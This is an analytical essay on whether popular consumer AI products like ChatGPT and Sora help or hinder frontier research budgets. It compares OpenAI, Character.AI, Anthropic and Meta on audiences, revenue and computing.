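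A company can't immediately turn money into chips. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 to serve users, leaving 60,000 for research. It then launches a video app that needs 10,000 of the research chips, which leaves researchers with 50,000. If the app earns enough to buy 20,000 chips the following year, researchers end up with 70,000. If the app loses money, researchers remain 10,000 chips short for as long as the company runs it, and the company has less money to buy more. A popular product can therefore delay research this year and pay for more of it next year, but only if it earns enough.

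### Sora and the "code red"

OpenAI faced this choice with Sora, a social app for AI-generated videos that it launched in September 2025. Some of its own researchers were uneasy. John Hallman, who worked on pretraining, wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary" but praised the team's efforts to design a positive experience, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push*. Rohan Pandey was harsher, inviting people who didn't want to build an "infinite AI TikTok slop machine" to join Periodic Labs, a start-up working on AI for science, as All Global News' *OpenAI Staff Concerns Over Social Media Strategy* reports. Pandey was recruiting for a different employer, so he had a reason to sharpen the contrast.

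OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the funding argument. He wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that "we are focused on AGI with almost all of our research effort", as TechCrunch quotes him. Both statements could be true without justifying Sora, because a video app can take little of the researchers' time but use many chips, and it helps pay for science only if it makes money or helps to raise it.

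In December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 was ahead on benchmarks and the leaderboard, Altman declared a "code red" and made ChatGPT the priority. He told staff to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks, according to Schechner and colleagues in the Wall Street Journal. He also asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of training that had made GPT-4o popular.

The side projects delayed by the memo were mostly other products, so the decision wasn't simply to put ChatGPT ahead of research. But the memo also set a goal for staff, and a researcher who spends a week improving a chatbot's ranking with voters can't spend that week on a harder problem. OpenAI's main business was under threat, and losing it would have damaged the research budget too. The decision made sense if OpenAI's funding depended on ChatGPT's popularity.

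### The turn to coding and business

By March 2026 OpenAI had decided to earn more of its money from coding and business customers. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told employees that the company was "orienting aggressively" towards productive uses and pausing "side quests" to focus on these customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. The following week OpenAI announced the end of Sora. It also pulled back from handling purchases inside ChatGPT, though it kept testing ads.

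Axios describes OpenAI's flashier consumer products as energy-hungry and unprofitable, which weakens Altman's defence of Sora. The app also brought complaints about deepfakes and copyright risks that a company preparing to sell shares would want to avoid, so a shortage of computing power may not have been the only reason it closed. The technology may still be useful for research. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the team would continue its work on simulating the world to advance robotics.

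The same day, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. OpenAI had also finished the initial development of its next major model. Altman evidently thinks money and computers are in short supply, even with a billion people using his product, since he is spending his own time looking for them.

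In August, Altman admitted in Heath's TIME article *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026) that "we clearly had some missteps as a company". He named product direction and pretraining, where he said "we fell behind where we wanted to be". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), OpenAI responded by combining the teams and computing behind ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. It also began winding down Sora, the Atlas web browser and a partnership with Disney.

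The evidence that ChatGPT was to blame is much stronger for the misstep about products than for the other one. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of the TIME story, says ChatGPT's explosive growth led OpenAI to neglect coding and business customers. It also gives almost the opposite explanation, that OpenAI cared too much about research and too little about products. Its models could solve problems in the laboratory, but the company paid less attention to whether a developer could resume an interrupted task or work with many files at once. Both explanations can be true, because building a chatbot for everyone and building a model that does well on tests can each draw attention away from what programmers need in their daily work.

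The slip in pretraining could have had purely technical causes, such as the failure to scale up that the forum user gw suspects, but some evidence suggests that commercial pressure affected training decisions. GPT-5 used less computing in training than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's analysis suggests that OpenAI probably chose not to put more time and computing into it because of market pressure. However, that pressure came from rivals with strong models as well as from the need to please ordinary users. The total computing behind GPT-5, including experiments, was also probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

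In September, an interviewer asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether having such a hit with consumers had almost been a negative. He replied that there was "some truth" to the claim that OpenAI was late to agents. He also said chat was "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", because people who use it in place of a search engine may not directly benefit from extra intelligence. This is a serious problem for the funding loop, because if a smarter model doesn't make ordinary users happier, their subscriptions can still pay for research but give the company little commercial reason to do it.

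Brockman still calls the billion users an investment. OpenAI hopes to move them from asking questions to handing over tasks, such as booking tickets, and the AI can suggest other tasks it could do. If users make this change, their willingness to pay should depend more on the model's capability, and ChatGPT's audience would give OpenAI a head start that a new competitor couldn't easily buy.

### Do engagement products show that OpenAI stopped believing in AGI?

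A sceptic could argue that a company expecting to build AGI within a few years would have better things to do than run a video feed like Sora, so OpenAI may have privately lowered its expectations and wanted to make money from the technology it already had.

The weakness in this argument is that a company can believe AGI is close and still run out of money before it gets there, so the belief gives it more reason to raise money quickly. Altman told TIME he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. His forecast is weak evidence by itself, since optimism helps a company sell shares, but OpenAI's projected spending on research computing also rose from $5 billion to $9 billion in the year it launched Sora.

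A company's cuts when chips are scarce are better evidence of its priorities. OpenAI cut Sora after six months, which is hard to explain if entertainment had replaced AGI as its real aim. But it then turned to products for programmers and businesses rather than moving everything into long-term research. That could be a way to pay for AGI or a sign that it wanted to become a more conventional software company.

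A consumer product may also be a source of training data. OpenAI's Atlas browser can show how people find a form, fill it in and recover when a page doesn't load, all of which an agent needs to learn. It is plausible that OpenAI built Atlas less to keep people online than to get data it couldn't find in ordinary text. Brockman singled out computer use among GPT-6 Astra's improvements. He said it had "crossed the threshold" for him, and described a model that can operate a screen, keyboard and mouse as an almost universal connector to other software.

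However, there is no public evidence that Atlas contributed to this. OpenAI has wanted an AI that could use a computer like a person since 2015, long before it had a browser, and a developer can train such a model in simulated environments. OpenAI's decision to wind Atlas down doesn't show whether Atlas helped, because the company may have collected enough data, found the data less useful than it hoped, or moved the features elsewhere.

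### Why Character.AI gave up

Character.AI tested the funding argument with far less money. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had worked on language models at Google, started the company in 2021 to "bring personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth". They pursued this through a consumer app where people chat with AI characters. By 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion.

In August 2024 both of Character.AI's founders returned to Google in a deal that PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’* puts at $2.7 billion. Google also got a licence to the company's technology and hired about a fifth of its staff, according to Capital Brief. The interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that Character.AI had largely abandoned the race to build language models against better-funded competitors. In 2025 his successor, Karandeep Anand,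 said the company "gave up" on its founders' aspirations. Futurism reports that it now relies more on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama.

The app was still popular, with 20 million users a month. But Sacra, a research firm, estimates that its annualised revenue was $30 million in July 2025, or $1.50 per user a year. In 2024, OpenAI spent that much on research computing in just over two days, on average.

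Character.AI's investors couldn't make up the difference either. Sacra lists its total funding as $193 million. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the middle of each range gives about $480 million, two and a half times what Character.AI had raised, not counting experiments. A smaller model would have cost much less but would have had to compete with models that other companies gave away.

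Lack of money is therefore enough to explain why Character.AI stopped, though the training signal may also have mattered. If conversations with millions of engaged users had done much to make its models generally intelligent, the company should have had an advantage that its rivals couldn't easily buy. Whatever advantage it had wasn't large enough to justify continuing. This is mild evidence for the critics, and it fits the studies of chat feedback, which found little or no gain in general ability.

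It is only mild evidence, because a good source of data doesn't help much if a company can't afford to train on it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the company's own models from before and after heavy training on user data, and nobody has published such a test. At the 2025 rate, Character.AI would have needed 90 years to take in from its users the $2.7 billion that Google paid. Google was evidently paying for people and technology rather than the income from a popular app.

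### Anthropic's different customers

Anthropic's growth came mainly from programmers and businesses. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was about $40 billion. It passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter, when it took in more than $11.5 billion, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026).

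Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI, $65 billion to $40 billion, is probably smaller than it looks. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. This inflates Anthropic's figure by comparison (You and Bye). But the cloud providers' share would have to be about 38% of Anthropic's reported revenue to erase the lead.

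Anthropic has also lost much less money than OpenAI, whose $13.5 billion loss in a single quarter was more than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic got this far even though, according to Epoch AI, it almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025.

Anthropic also faces the conflict between products and research, because serving businesses uses chips too. In *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*, Neowin quotes its finance chief, Krishna Rao, who said a new deal with Google and Broadcom was meant both to serve a rapidly growing customer base and to develop better models. But a business that uses Claude to write software will probably notice if the next model can finish a job that the last one couldn't, and may then buy more.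 The same skill helps Anthropic's own researchers. Someone who uses a chatbot to look up recipes provides neither benefit.

Anthropic is still an imperfect counterexample. Claude is a chatbot too, and Anthropic raised money in a market that ChatGPT had helped to create. If hundreds of millions of people had not tried chatbots in 2023, investors might have been much slower to fund a company that sold coding tools. A popular chatbot may therefore have been important for the industry even if Anthropic did not need one of its own.

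### Meta and the limits of the comparison

Meta has the largest audience of the four companies, with billions of people on its social apps, and its stated aim is "personal superintelligence". Like OpenAI, it launched a feed of AI-generated videos in 2025. *OpenAI, Meta Diversify AI Product Lines* describes the feed as one of several products designed to boost revenue and engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* shows that Meta has also trained chatbots directly for engagement.

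Meta doesn't need a popular chatbot to pay for research, because advertising on Facebook and Instagram was already paying for it before ChatGPT existed. Its record is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbot revenue leads to general intelligence, but a better test of whether a huge audience and long experience of holding people's attention help a company build capable models. The early evidence was discouraging. The public version of Llama 4 Maverick did poorly on Arena, even though knowing what users like should have been one of Meta's strengths. But that was in April 2025, before most of the company's work on superintelligence.

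| Company | Audience | Main sources of money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About a billion ChatGPT users | Investors and subscriptions, with businesses now supplying most sales | Research grew, but the company was late to agents and fell behind in pretraining |
| Character.AI | 20 million a month | Investors and the deal with Google | Stopped trying to build frontier models |
| Anthropic | Mainly programmers and businesses | Business customers and investors | Overtook OpenAI in revenue with less computing in 2025 |
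| Meta | Billions across its social apps | Advertising on those apps | Still pursuing "personal superintelligence" |

Character.AI shows that millions of engaged users don't guarantee enough money for frontier research, and Anthropic shows that a company can fund such research mainly through other customers. But the table doesn't show how much an extra million users adds to a research budget or takes away from it, because the four companies are a small selection of well-known cases and also differ in their founders, timing and access to chips. Google would complicate any pattern, since Gemini has more than a billion monthly users but Google could pay for its research out of an older business.

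The most important comparison for OpenAI is with a hypothetical version of itself that never released ChatGPT. That company would have had a larger share of its chips free for research, but probably far fewer chips in total. It might have started on coding agents sooner or run out of money in 2024. OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by publishing how many chips ChatGPT, its other products and its long-term research used each month, and which experiments it delayed when a product went viral.
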